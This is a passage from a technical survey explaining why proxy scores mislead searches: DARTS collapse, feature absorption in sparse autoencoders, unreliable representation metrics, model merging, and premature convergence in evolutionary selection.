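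They also found that stronger regularisation during the search keeps the curvature low. When they searched for networks that estimate depth from pairs of images, the strongest data augmentation raised the mixture's validation error from 4.49 without augmentation to 7.45, the worst result, but lowered the extracted network's test error from 3.83 to 2.33, the best result. Choosing the augmentation by the mixture's validation error would therefore have ruled out the best setting.

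Later results suggest that curvature is a warning sign rather than the cause. Chu and colleagues compared two searches on S3 with similarly large eigenvalues, 0.52 and 0.42, whose networks reached 94.84 and 97.58 per cent accuracy. In *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020), two searches on S2 ended with eigenvalues of 0.133 and 0.429, yet their networks' accuracies differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. One likely reason is that the Taylor argument applies to a network that keeps the mixture's weights, but the extracted network is trained with new weights, which can recover the accuracy lost in extraction.

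### How skip connections help the mixture train

Chu and colleagues argue that during the search, a skip connection is a candidate for the final network and also makes the mixture easier to train. If a layer computes $f(X)$ and adds its input multiplied by $\beta$, the gradient passing back through it is multiplied by $f' + \beta$. When $\beta$ is small, this gradient can shrink at every layer until the early layers barely learn. To test whether training increases $\beta$, they gave every skip connection in a standard 50-layer network a trainable $\beta$. It tended towards 1 whether it started at 0, 0.5 or 1.

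The repair separates the two roles by adding an extra skip connection to every edge, which does not compete with the candidate operations. Its weight starts at 1 and falls to zero by the end of the search. On S3, the average error was 4.58 per cent without the extra connection, 3.11 with a starting weight of 0.1, 2.76 with 0.7 and 2.65 with 1. This steady improvement is good evidence that the extra connection matters. The repair assumes that the share the candidate skip connection still receives reflects its value to the final network.

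A related explanation is that a skip connection passes on a useful signal from the first step, while convolutions start with random weights. Its advantage should therefore be largest at the beginning, but Liang and colleagues found that the number of skip connections rose late in the search. The early advantage may still matter because the softmax makes the operations compete for a fixed total. *Fair DARTS* (2019) argues that this exclusive competition lets an operation with an unfair advantage drive out the others, and it gives each operation an independent strength instead.

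The S4 search space has no skip connections, and DARTS chose noise there instead, so an unfair advantage for skip connections can't explain that failure. Adding the extra skip connection still cut the error on S4 from 7.20 to 2.86 per cent, so it must do more than cancel that advantage.

### Large shares for operations that contribute little

In *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) trace much of the problem to the extraction step. They fixed one edge of a trained mixture on S2 to a single operation and retrained the rest until it converged. The skip connection had the larger $\alpha$ on 12 of the 14 edges, but the convolution gave the higher accuracy on half of them.

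Their explanation starts from an observation about residual networks, in which successive layers refine the same estimate instead of computing something new. Swapping two layers in each stage of such a network lowered its accuracy from 93.9 to 83.2 per cent, whereas a plain network fell from 92.7 to 9.8. The DARTS mixture behaved like the residual network, falling only from 88.4 to 81.1 when they swapped edges. If $m^*$ is the ideal estimate and the two operations' errors are uncorrelated, the shares that minimise the variance of the combined error satisfy

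$$\frac{p_{skip}}{p_{conv}} = \frac{\text{Var}(o(x) - m^*)}{\text{Var}(x - m^*)}$$

where $o(x)$ is the output of the convolution. The input $x$ is usually closer to $m^*$ because it already combines several operations from the previous edge. Suppose its error has a variance of 1 and the convolution's has a variance of 3. The skip connection then gets a share of 75 per cent, and the mixture's error has a variance of 0.75. The convolution has reduced the variance by a quarter but loses the edge. If the same happens on every edge, the extracted cell only passes its input along and refines nothing.

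This account also explains why the problem grows over time. As the mixture improves, $x$ gets closer to $m^*$, so the skip connection's share rises. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between the two shares widened as the mixture's validation accuracy increased.

Their repair chooses operations without using $\alpha$. It goes through the edges in random order, removes each operation on an edge in turn, and keeps the one whose removal lowers the mixture's validation accuracy most. It then trains the mixture for a few more epochs before moving to the next edge. In the original DARTS space, this reduced the average error from 3.00 to 2.61 per cent. The extra training alone, with operations still chosen by $\alpha$, gave 2.85, so the new criterion accounts for most of the gain. The repair assumes that the shared weights are good enough to show what each operation contributes.

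Wang and colleagues also tried holding all the shares equal throughout the search. On NAS-Bench-201, the error was 45.7 per cent for DARTS, 11.9 per cent with the new selection rule, and 6.2 per cent with both the new rule and equal shares. Extraction therefore caused most of the damage, but learning $\alpha$ also made the mixture worse. In the original space, equal shares gave an error of 2.87 per cent, so learning $\alpha$ helped there.

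### How much accuracy the repairs recover

The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Method | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 3.84 | 4.85 | 3.34 | 7.20 |
| Random search with shared weights | 3.23 | 3.66 | 2.95 | 8.07 |
| Stopping when curvature rises | 3.01 | 3.26 | 2.74 | 3.71 |
| Best of four regularisation strengths | 2.78 | 3.31 | 2.51 | 3.56 |
| Extra skip connection | 2.68 | 2.63 | 2.42 | 2.86 |
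| Selection by removal | 3.50 | 2.79 | 2.49 | 2.64 |
| Selection by removal, equal shares | 2.86 | 2.59 | 2.52 | 2.58 |

Every repair beats DARTS in all four search spaces, while DARTS does worse than random search in three of them. Small differences between the repairs mean little, partly because Chu and colleagues report the lowest error of three networks for the extra skip connection, while Zela and colleagues chose among four networks by validation results, which biases the result less in a method's favor.

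The gains are smaller in Liu and colleagues' original DARTS search space. There, choosing among four regularisation strengths gave an average error of 2.95 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.91 per cent for DARTS. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the error from 20.6 to 18.0 per cent.

Another limit of early stopping, according to *TF-NAS* (2020), is that it ends the search when collapse begins but does not remove the cause. In the paper's ImageNet test, an early-stopped search gave 75.7 per cent accuracy, and the paper's own method, stopped at the same epoch, gave 76.1 per cent.

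### Research on DARTS in 2025 and 2026

*Designing Compact Neural Architectures via Neuron Gating and Mixed Activation* (2026) describes early stopping as an effective fix for the collapse. Jha, Moradian and colleagues (2025) give reason for more caution in *confopt*, pointing out that researchers have developed and compared most fixes in the original DARTS space, where many reported gains are within the noise. They ran seven methods on nine variants of that space, made the final network the same size as the search network, and trained it on data the search had not used.

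The ranking of the methods changed between variants. With a single large cell, DARTS averaged 76.0 per cent accuracy and PC-DARTS, a later method, averaged 86.8. In a deep, narrow variant whose convolutions had built-in skip connections, DARTS had the highest average of the seven methods, 81.4 per cent. SmoothDARTS, which was designed to reduce curvature, had the lowest, 75.0. Each average comes from one architecture trained with nine settings, so chance in the search could explain some of the reversals.

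Banning skip connections does not always help either. It lowered DARTS's average from 84.9 to 81.2 per cent in a deep variant and barely changed it in a wide, shallow one, from 87.6 to 87.7 per cent.

Researchers still use and modify DARTS. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) treats it as a standard formulation, and *G-ICSO-NAS* (2026) combines gradient steps with a population-based swarm search. *MIDAS* (2026) lets the shares on each edge depend on the input image. In that paper's test with 100 search epochs, double the usual number, plain DARTS again filled its cell with skip connections, while MIDAS remained stable. With weaker regularisation, MIDAS became less stable but did not collapse.

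## Choosing learned representations by a substitute score

Architecture search has a definite target, the accuracy of the fully trained network, even when measuring it for every candidate is impractical. The usefulness of a learned representation, however, depends on later tasks that may not exist yet when researchers choose an encoder, so they score representations by properties they can measure immediately.

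### Sparse autoencoders and feature absorption

Inside a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) becomes a list of activations, and a single activation usually responds to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to rewrite the list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, ideally with one direction per concept. Its encoder computes a strength for every direction, called a latent, and most latents are zero. Its decoder adds up the directions whose latents are active. For an activation $x$, a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and latents $z_i$, the usual training loss is

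$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight on sparsity. Some designs fix the average number of active latents, called L0, instead of penalising their size.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to learn a dictionary that matches the concepts the language model uses. Nobody has a list of those concepts, so the training loss is a proxy. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent and still reveal nothing about the model.

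In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a fault they call feature absorption, which appears at ordinary sizes. Let $g$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for the word "short", so the activation for "short" contains $g + s$. A researcher wants one latent for each direction, with both active on "short". But if the second latent's direction changes from $s$ to $g + s$ and the first latent stays at zero on "short", the reconstruction is just as accurate with one active latent instead of two. The first latent still looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it misses "short".

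They also prove that the loss favours it. Let $\delta$ run from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one is. If every feature has a strength of one, the two latents contribute

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

to the sparsity term, while the reconstruction error stays at zero for every $\delta$. In their toy experiment, the general feature was present in 25 per cent of inputs and the specific one in 5 per cent. Full absorption lowers the sum from 0.30 to 0.25 and makes the general latent miss a fifth of its cases. The proof lets the merged direction be longer than the others. If all directions must have unit length, the merged latent needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$ and the sum is about 0.27, so absorption still lowers the loss.

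The example comes from an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One latent detected tokens starting with S fairly well but did not fire on "short"; a latent for that word fired instead. Switching off the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent, switching it off had no significant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs.

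### A wrong dictionary with a lower error

Absorption requires one feature to imply another. If an SAE may use too few latents at once, it is enough that two features often occur together. Take an invented case with two perpendicular features of strength one. They occur together in 40 per cent of inputs and alone in 10 per cent each, and the SAE may use only one latent per input. With the correct directions, it misses one feature whenever both are present, which gives an average squared error of 0.4. If each latent's direction tilts toward the other by an angle $\theta$, the error becomes

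$$0.4(1 - \sin 2\theta) + 0.2 \sin^2 \theta$$

For small angles, the first term falls much faster than the second rises, so gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. The error reaches its minimum of 0.09 at about 38 degrees, where each latent is a nearly even mixture of the two features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, proved a general version of this result and measured the effect in a toy model with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. When they allowed only five active latents, the error was 2.73 for a trained SAE and 4.88 for the true dictionary. Papers on new SAE designs usually plot reconstruction error against sparsity, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would look worse than the trained SAE.

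Starting with the wrong sparsity can also cause premature convergence. An SAE that began with 20 active latents and decreased to 11 during training learned the right features. One that began with 2 and increased to 11 still had many wrong features, apparently because it was stuck in a local minimum. Many public SAEs may have this problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs with fewer than 100 active latents are very common, but in their tests on two language models, the latents worked best as concept detectors when around 200 were active.

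### Whether better scores bring better dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and compared them on eight metrics. The Matryoshka design ranked fifth on reconstruction with fewer than 100 active latents. But with 40 to 200 active latents, it led on five of the eight metrics, including absorption and how well single latents detect concepts.

A Matryoshka SAE divides its latents into nested groups and is trained so that each group reconstructs the input by itself. If "starts with S" belongs to a small early group and "short" only to a larger one, the "short" latent cannot supply the S direction when the early group reconstructs the input. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, in a toy model, absorption occurs in a standard SAE but not in a Matryoshka SAE.

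The proxy also improved while the target got worse as dictionary size increased. Expanding the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved reconstruction in every design but worsened absorption in all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Reconstruction was still useful for ruling out a poor design. The original ReLU design reconstructed worst, and other designs beat it on five of the eight metrics.

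The metrics that replaced reconstruction also have faults. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested several of them on 35 SAEs trained on artificial data with known features. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier trained on a few latents detects a concept. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR) switch off the latents most closely tied to a concept and measure how classifiers change. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with how closely the dictionary matched the true features.

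| Metric | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Even at its best setting, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a real language model, when 50 or more latents were switched off, TPP scores fell as training went on. Two of Matryoshka's five wins were on SCR and TPP, so those two wins should be given little weight.

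*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides better support for the design. It compared five designs on artificial data with 16,384 known features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse, because it was fitting the overlap between features.

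The artificial features are exact linear directions, the case SAEs are designed for. Even so, the best SAE detected the true features with an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Ordinary classifiers trained on labeled activations reached 0.97.

Reconstruction error remains popular partly because it is precise. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants with three random seeds each and compared them on 34 metrics. Only seven distinguished them reliably, and four of those measured reconstruction. Two others came from a version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of the usual five. On many of the remaining metrics, a different variant scored best for each seed. Researchers comparing similar designs therefore often have to choose between a precise score with a known bias and a more relevant score that is mostly noise.

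Sparse probing held up best in the audit, but a high score on it does not prove that an SAE has learned much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose decoder or encoder was frozen at random values. On probes using five latents, the frozen versions scored only 3 to 8 per cent lower. An SAE whose random decoder directions could move slightly preserved the language model's predictions about as well as a fully trained ReLU SAE, and sometimes better.

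### Effective rank

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder without labels, and one way it fails is dimensional collapse, where the outputs fill only a few of the available dimensions. *RankMe* (2022) uses this failure to score encoders. Put the outputs for many inputs into a matrix, and let $\sigma_k$ be its singular values, which measure how much the outputs extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is

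$$\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right) \quad \text{where} \quad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

A matrix with four equal singular values has an effective rank of 4. A matrix with singular values of 97, 1, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.18, although its ordinary rank is also 4.

*RankMe* reports that this score, computed on the training data, predicts how well an encoder will do on other data sets. That would be useful because most self-supervised methods otherwise use ImageNet's labelled validation images to tune their hyperparameters. But the evidence comes from encoders produced by ordinary training, and a search that optimised the score directly could raise it without improving the encoder. In the example, stretching the three weak directions until all four singular values are equal raises the effective rank from 1.18 to 4. The stretch is reversible, so the best linear classifier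 on the new outputs makes the same predictions as before. Adding random noise to the outputs would also raise the score while destroying information. Effective rank can therefore reveal a collapsed encoder, but a search should not maximise it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a label-free score for SAEs, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, so a high score suggests a bad dictionary. In the toy model, the score was lowest at the true count of 11 active latents. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active latents, close to where sparse probing performance peaked. On one Gemma layer, however, it was nearly flat over a wide range above that point. They therefore recommend the score mainly for ruling out clearly wrong numbers of active latents, especially numbers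 that are too low. The score would fail as an objective because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular and would score well.

### Disentanglement

A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers corresponds to one factor in the data, such as the size or colour of an object. Researchers have proposed many methods for learning such representations without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

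To see why, suppose size $a$ and colour $b$ are independent normal variables with the same variance. Then $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent and normal with that variance. A decoder that first undoes this mixing produces the same images from the mixed pair as the original decoder does from the true pair. Any score computed from the images and the distribution of the representation is therefore the same for both pairs, so it cannot be used to identify which pair is disentangled.

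Locatello and colleagues found in experiments that the methods enforced the properties their losses encouraged, but they found no apparent way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. More disentanglement also did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn a later task. A follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the metrics do not always agree on which representations are disentangled, even though they can use the true factors.

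Both papers recommend that researchers state their assumptions openly. One such assumption is sparsity, which can single out one rotation because mixing features usually makes more latents active. In absorption, however, the mixed dictionary is sparser.

### Evolutionary merging of trained models

Model merging builds a new network from the weights of several trained ones. Merged models can be scored on an actual task, which is much closer to the target than sparsity or rank. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) starts from task vectors, the differences between each specialised model's weights and those of their common base model. For each layer, numerical settings control how many of these differences to keep and how strongly to weight them. An evolutionary algorithm such as CMA-ES tunes the settings by drawing candidates from a normal distribution and shifting the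 distribution toward the best ones. Fitness is accuracy on mathematics problems or, for questions about images, word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from a search over data flow, which keeps the weights unchanged and reorders or repeats layers taken from different models. In both cases, the evaluator runs the finished network, so shared weights and short training do not bias the score.

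A merged model can still score well on a small benchmark by luck, as in hyperparameter tuning. Merging two models, each with 32 blocks plus an input and an output layer, involves 136 settings if each block or layer has two settings per parent. Suppose the benchmark has 250 questions and the search compares 1,000 merges that are all truly 50 per cent accurate. If their mistakes were independent, the winner would score about 10 percentage points too high. If any two merges differed in correctness on only a tenth of the questions, as merges of the same parents might, the winner would score about 4.6 points too high.

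A small benchmark is tempting because evaluating so many models takes a lot of computation, as *Model Merging* (2026) notes. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* reports that Bayesian optimisation finds competitive merges with far fewer evaluations, particularly when the search only adjusts continuous mixing weights. In the example, comparing 100 merges instead of 1,000 would also reduce the inflation, but only from 4.6 to about 3.5 points.

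Fresh questions from the same benchmark would reveal this inflation, but they would not show whether the merge has lost other abilities. If the fitness covers only mathematics, a merge that solves one more problem than another scores higher even if it writes much worse prose. Checking for such losses requires tasks not used in the search. If the fitness is word overlap, someone also has to check whether the answers are correct, because a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one.

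Fisher-weighted merging avoids the search by computing a single merge from a formula, so it cannot select a merge that scored well by chance. It sets each weight to an average across the models, giving more influence to the models for which that weight matters most. However, the formula relies on an approximation of the loss around each model's own optimum and does not measure the merged network's performance.

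## How a population loses its diversity

A search can converge too early even when every score is accurate. In the eight-network example, only convolution networks remained in the population even though every candidate was fully trained, because selection discarded the attention networks before they could improve. Selection is meant to remove some variety, since a search that kept every candidate would make no use of its scores. Chance also removes variants, regardless of their quality.

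### One generation of tournament selection

Many evolutionary searches replace the whole population each round, called a generation. To choose parents by tournament, the search draws $s$ candidates at random, copies the best one, returns all $s$ to the population, and repeats until the copies fill a new population. Crossover and mutation then alter the copies, and the evaluator scores the results.

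For example, six candidates, A to F, are ranked from best to worst and selected by tournaments of two. If the six draws are C and E, A and D, B and F, A and C, D and E, and B and C, the winners are C, A, B, A, D and B. A and B now fill four of the six places, and E and F have left no copies. In a large population, about 43 per cent of candidates leave no copy when the tournament size $s$ is 2, and about 67 per cent when $s$ is 7.

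### How fast the best candidate takes over

Suppose a population contains a single best candidate and selection acts without crossover or mutation. Günter Rudolph defines the takeover time as the expected number of rounds until copies of that candidate fill the population. Goldberg and Deb introduced the idea in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (1991) and calculated the takeover time for several selection rules.

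For tournaments, let $Q$ be the share of the population that is not a copy of the best candidate. A tournament copies one of these others only if all $s$ entrants come from that share, so $Q$ becomes $Q^s$ after one generation and $Q^{s^t}$ after $t$. In a population of $n$, the share starts at $1 - 1/n$, and the takeover is practically complete when it reaches $1/n$:

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{s^t} = \frac{1}{n} \quad \text{gives} \quad s^t \approx n \ln n, \quad \text{so} \quad t \approx \frac{\ln n + \ln \ln n}{\ln s}$$

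With 1,000 candidates, the best one takes over the population in about 13 generations when $s$ is 2 and in fewer than 5 when $s$ is 7. The table shows its expected share of the population as a percentage.

| Generation | Tournaments of 2 | Tournaments of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 91 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 100 |
| 8 | 23 | 100 |
| 10 | 64 | 100 |
| 12 | 98 | 100 |

With tournaments of two, the population still looks varied after six generations, but after twelve almost every candidate is a copy of the same one. A larger population barely delays this, because the takeover time grows only with the logarithm of the population size $n$. Even with a million candidates, takeover needs only about 24 generations.

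Takeover time varies widely between selection rules. An older rule makes each candidate's chance of becoming a parent proportional to its score. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Goldberg and Deb's formula gives this rule a takeover time of about 6,900 generations for 1,000 candidates. Selection weakens as the population improves, because the remaining scores are nearly equal.

The formula describes averages, but a single best candidate can disappear by chance. With tournaments of two, it has a 14 per cent chance of leaving no copy in the first generation and about a 20 per cent chance of dying out eventually. Many searches therefore carry the best candidate unchanged into the next generation. This practice, known as elitism, removes the risk but speeds up the takeover.

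Real searches also mutate the copies, so the population fills with close relatives rather than exact duplicates. Goldberg and Deb warn that a search won't find the best possible solution within the takeover time. They use this time to estimate how long a search can run before mutation becomes the main source of new candidates.

### Random drift

A population loses variety even if all its candidates have the same score. When a search draws $N$ parents at random, with replacement, from $N$ candidates, some candidates get two or three copies and about 37 per cent get none. Biologists call the resulting random change genetic drift.

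Let $H$ be the chance that two random draws from the population differ at a given gene, meaning one position in the candidate's encoding. In the next generation, two draws hit the same candidate with probability $1/N$, in which case they can't differ. Otherwise they hit two candidates whose parents were themselves random draws from the old population. On average, therefore,

$$H_t = H_0 \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^t$$

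Through drift, a population of 100 loses half its diversity in about 69 generations, and one of 1,000 in about 690. A larger population therefore protects diversity against drift much better than against selection.

Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, measured drift by giving every candidate the same score and switching off crossover and mutation. With parents drawn independently, populations of 100, 200 and 400 became completely uniform after an average of 205, 394 and 818 generations, about twice the population size in each case.

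A search can slow drift with almost no overhead by changing how it draws parents. If every candidate enters exactly two tournaments, instead of a random number, about 75 per cent become parents rather than 63 per cent. In Gulayeva and colleagues' tests with 100 candidates and ten-bit strings, such a population took 396 generations on average to become uniform, compared with 175 under independent draws. Stochastic universal sampling gives each candidate its expected number of copies, rounded up or down. When all scores are equal, every candidate gets exactly one copy, and none of these populations became uniform within 100,000 generations. Neither method slows the takeover by a candidate with a better score.

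Drift does the most harm to genes that affect the score only slightly. As Goldberg and Deb explain, such a gene can settle on the wrong value because the candidates carrying that value happened to have good values for other genes. By the time the important genes have settled and selection can act on the small effect, the right value may be gone from the population.

### Measuring the diversity that remains

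In his 1975 thesis, Kenneth De Jong counted a gene as converged when 95 per cent of the population shared the same value. At that point $H$ is 0.095, compared with 0.5 when the population is evenly split between two values. The rarer value is still present, but under drift alone it has only a 5 per cent chance of spreading to the whole population. An engineer can track the share of genes that have converged, or the average of $H$ over all genes.

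Both measures compare encodings, and different encodings can describe the same thing. One simple network appears in 31 versions in NAS-Bench-201, and a population made up of only those versions could look varied by either measure. The gap between the best score and the average takes less computation to measure, and it shrinks as a population converges. But the gap is also small when many quite different candidates score alike, so it can wrongly suggest convergence.

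### Why crossover cannot restore a lost variant

Crossover only recombines values that the parents already have. For example, a feature search over 30 variables might take each position of a child from one parent or the other. Two random parents differ at about 15 positions, and a pair that differs at exactly 15 can produce 32,768 different children. A pair that differs at only two positions can produce four, and two of those are copies of the parents. If every candidate has dropped the same variable, crossover can't bring it back.

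Mutation can restore lost values, but the wait depends on how many must return together. In a population of 100 candidates where mutation flips each bit with a probability of 1 per cent, a particular lost value reappears about once per generation. If three lost values are useful only in combination, they appear together in one child about once in 10,000 generations. This calculation assumes that mutation produces every value equally often. That assumption fails when language models write the mutations, as a later section explains.

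### Lucky scores that nobody checks

A noisy evaluator can make a population lose its diversity much faster than drift alone would. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good but their scores contain random errors. Drift alone would make the population uniform in about 2,000 generations. If the search uses tournaments of two and each unchanged copy keeps its parent's stored score, the candidate with the luckiest score takes over in about 13 generations. If the evaluator instead scores every copy afresh in each generation, a lucky score helps for only one generation, and the population takes about 1,500 generations to become uniform.

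Even with fresh scores, noise makes selection improve the population less, but selection still eliminates just as many candidates. Miller and Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* predicts the selection pressure of a tournament from the expected maximum of $s$ draws, the same quantity that describes the winner of a whole search. With exact, normally distributed scores, the parents chosen by tournaments of two average 0.56 standard deviations above the population mean. If error makes up half the variance of the scores, the parents' target values average only 0.40 standard deviations above the mean. With or without this error, 43 per cent of candidates leave no copy, because tournaments depend only on the order of the scores.

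Measuring scores again seems the obvious remedy, yet theory gives it mixed support. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* analyses a search with one parent and one child on strings of $n$ bits, where the score counts the ones before the first zero. If the search re-measures the parent at every comparison, it becomes impractically slow once noise affects more than a share of about $(\ln n)/n^2$ of the evaluations. Each new measurement is another chance for a good parent to get an unfairly low score and lose its place to a worse child. If the search keeps the parent's first score, and a share $q$ of evaluations misread one random bit, it needs on average at most about

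$$\frac{1+q}{(1-q)^2} \, n^2$$

steps, which is $1.9n^2$ when a fifth of the evaluations are wrong.

*Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) found the same pattern on an even simpler problem. Re-measuring tolerated far less noise than measuring once, and did better only when combined with a softened threshold, which makes small apparent improvements harder to accept. However, the first of these papers cites earlier proofs that an ant-colony search, which builds routes from the record of past ones, essentially cannot solve noisy shortest-path problems unless it re-measures its solutions.

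The one-parent results leave the question open for populations, because a search with one parent has no diversity to lose. In a population, a lucky candidate also displaces others that might have been useful in a later generation.

### Slowing selection down

The simplest remedy is to lower the selection pressure, either by using smaller tournaments or by sometimes letting the worse candidate win. If the better of two candidates wins 60 per cent of the time, the takeover among 1,000 candidates lasts about 69 generations instead of 13. Progress is also slower, because the parents then average only 0.11 standard deviations above the population mean instead of 0.56. Weaker selection also cannot preserve variety for longer than drift allows. A population of 100 whose parents are drawn independently will be nearly uniform after a few hundred generations, however weak the selection is.

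In *Tournament versus Fitness Uniform Selection*, Legg, Hutter and Kumar describe the same trade-off and examine a more radical rule, which favours candidates from score levels that contain few others. The rule keeps selecting low scorers as parents, so some evaluations go to their children.

### Protecting candidates that differ

Fitness sharing lowers a candidate's score when the population contains others like it. If $f_i$ is the original score and $d_{ij}$ the distance between candidates $i$ and $j$, selection uses

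$$f_i' = \frac{f_i}{\sum_j \text{sh}(d_{ij})} \quad \text{where} \quad \text{sh}(d) = \begin{cases} 1 - (d/\sigma)^\alpha & \text{if } d < \sigma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The radius $\sigma$ determines which candidates count as similar, and $\alpha$, often set to 1, controls how quickly the penalty falls with distance. The sum includes the candidate itself, so a candidate with no neighbours keeps its full score.

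Suppose 30 candidates form two tight groups far apart, one scoring 10 and the other 5. Ordinary selection would eliminate the second group. Sharing divides each candidate's score by the size of its group, so the groups balance at 20 and 10 members, where every candidate has a shared score of 0.5. If chance reduces the smaller group to five, its members have a shared score of 1.0 and the other 25 candidates have 0.4, so selection makes the smaller group grow back. Goldberg and Deb recommend methods of this type because they also counter drift between equally good alternatives.

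Sharing needs a meaningful distance measure and a suitable radius, and an engineer may not know either in advance. It also compares every pair of candidates, which is about 500,000 pairs in a population of 1,000. When candidates' scores are close, sharing can outweigh selection for the better ones. Two groups with accuracies of 95 and 90 per cent would settle at almost equal sizes, so nearly half the evaluations would go to the worse group unless the engineer rescaled the scores first.

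Crowding has a similar effect by changing which candidate a child replaces. In one common version, two parents produce two children, and each child competes only with the parent it resembles more. A good convolution network can't displace an attention network, because its children compete with other convolution networks. This takes only a few distance calculations per child and needs no radius. However, a better design spreads slowly, and a candidate with a lucky score keeps its place until a similar child beats that score.

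### Islands and restarts

An island model divides the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange candidates. Suppose 1,000 candidates live on ten islands of 100, arranged in a ring, and each island sends a copy of its best candidate to the next one every 20 generations. With tournaments of two, a superior candidate takes over its own island in about nine generations and the whole ring in about 190, compared with 13 in an undivided population. Meanwhile, the islands can develop different solutions, and each can run on a separate machine.

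The engineer must choose the number and size of the islands, how they are connected, how often they exchange candidates, and which candidates move. Frequent exchange makes the islands behave like one population, while rare exchange keeps good candidates from spreading. Each island also drifts faster because it is small, although different islands usually drift toward different values. Goldberg and Deb caution that neither large nor multiple populations are a general cure, because crossover may fail to combine what the separate islands find into one working candidate.

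Restarting discards the population and begins again from random candidates. If one run has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the best region, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs reaches it is 89 per cent. But if ten runs share a fixed budget, each gets a tenth of the evaluations and has to repeat the early progress. As the DARTS searches showed, restarts achieve little when the proxy leads every run to the same poor result.

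### Removing the oldest candidate

A search that adds one child at a time must also remove one candidate each time, and the choice of which to remove affects selection pressure as much as the choice of parents does. Goldberg and Deb analysed Genitor, an algorithm that always deletes the worst member. Even if Genitor chose parents at random, the best of 1,000 candidates would take over the population after about 7,000 children. With parents chosen about as strictly as in tournaments of two, it would take about 3,500. They argue that such rapid growth increases premature convergence, and suspect that this is why Genitor's developer turned to large or multiple populations.

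The rule that Real and colleagues call ageing evolution removes the oldest member instead, so a higher score does not keep a candidate in the population longer. Selection of parents can still strongly favour high scores. In their search, with samples of 25 from a population of 100, a network that stays the best throughout its life of 100 rounds has about 22 children. Only 5 per cent of mutations leave the architecture unchanged, so about one of those children is an exact copy. The population regularly loses its best member, so the search keeps a record of every network it has scored and returns the best one.

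Real and colleagues compared this rule with a version that removed the worst network in each random sample. They used five combinations of data set and search space, with small networks trained for only four epochs. Ageing gave significantly higher average accuracy in all but one, a version of ImageNet on which the searches were extremely short. In the two larger search spaces, every run with ageing beat every run without it. Three full-size runs, one with ageing and two without, also favoured ageing, though so few runs are weak evidence.

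Ageing could help because it shortens the lives of networks that scored well by luck, as Real and colleagues suspect, or because it lowers selection pressure. Their toy problem with noisy scores helps to separate the two explanations, because they tuned the population and sample sizes separately for each rule. The rules performed about equally well on short strings, and ageing did increasingly better as the strings grew longer. If ageing only lowered the pressure, a smaller sample should have given the other rule much of the same benefit.

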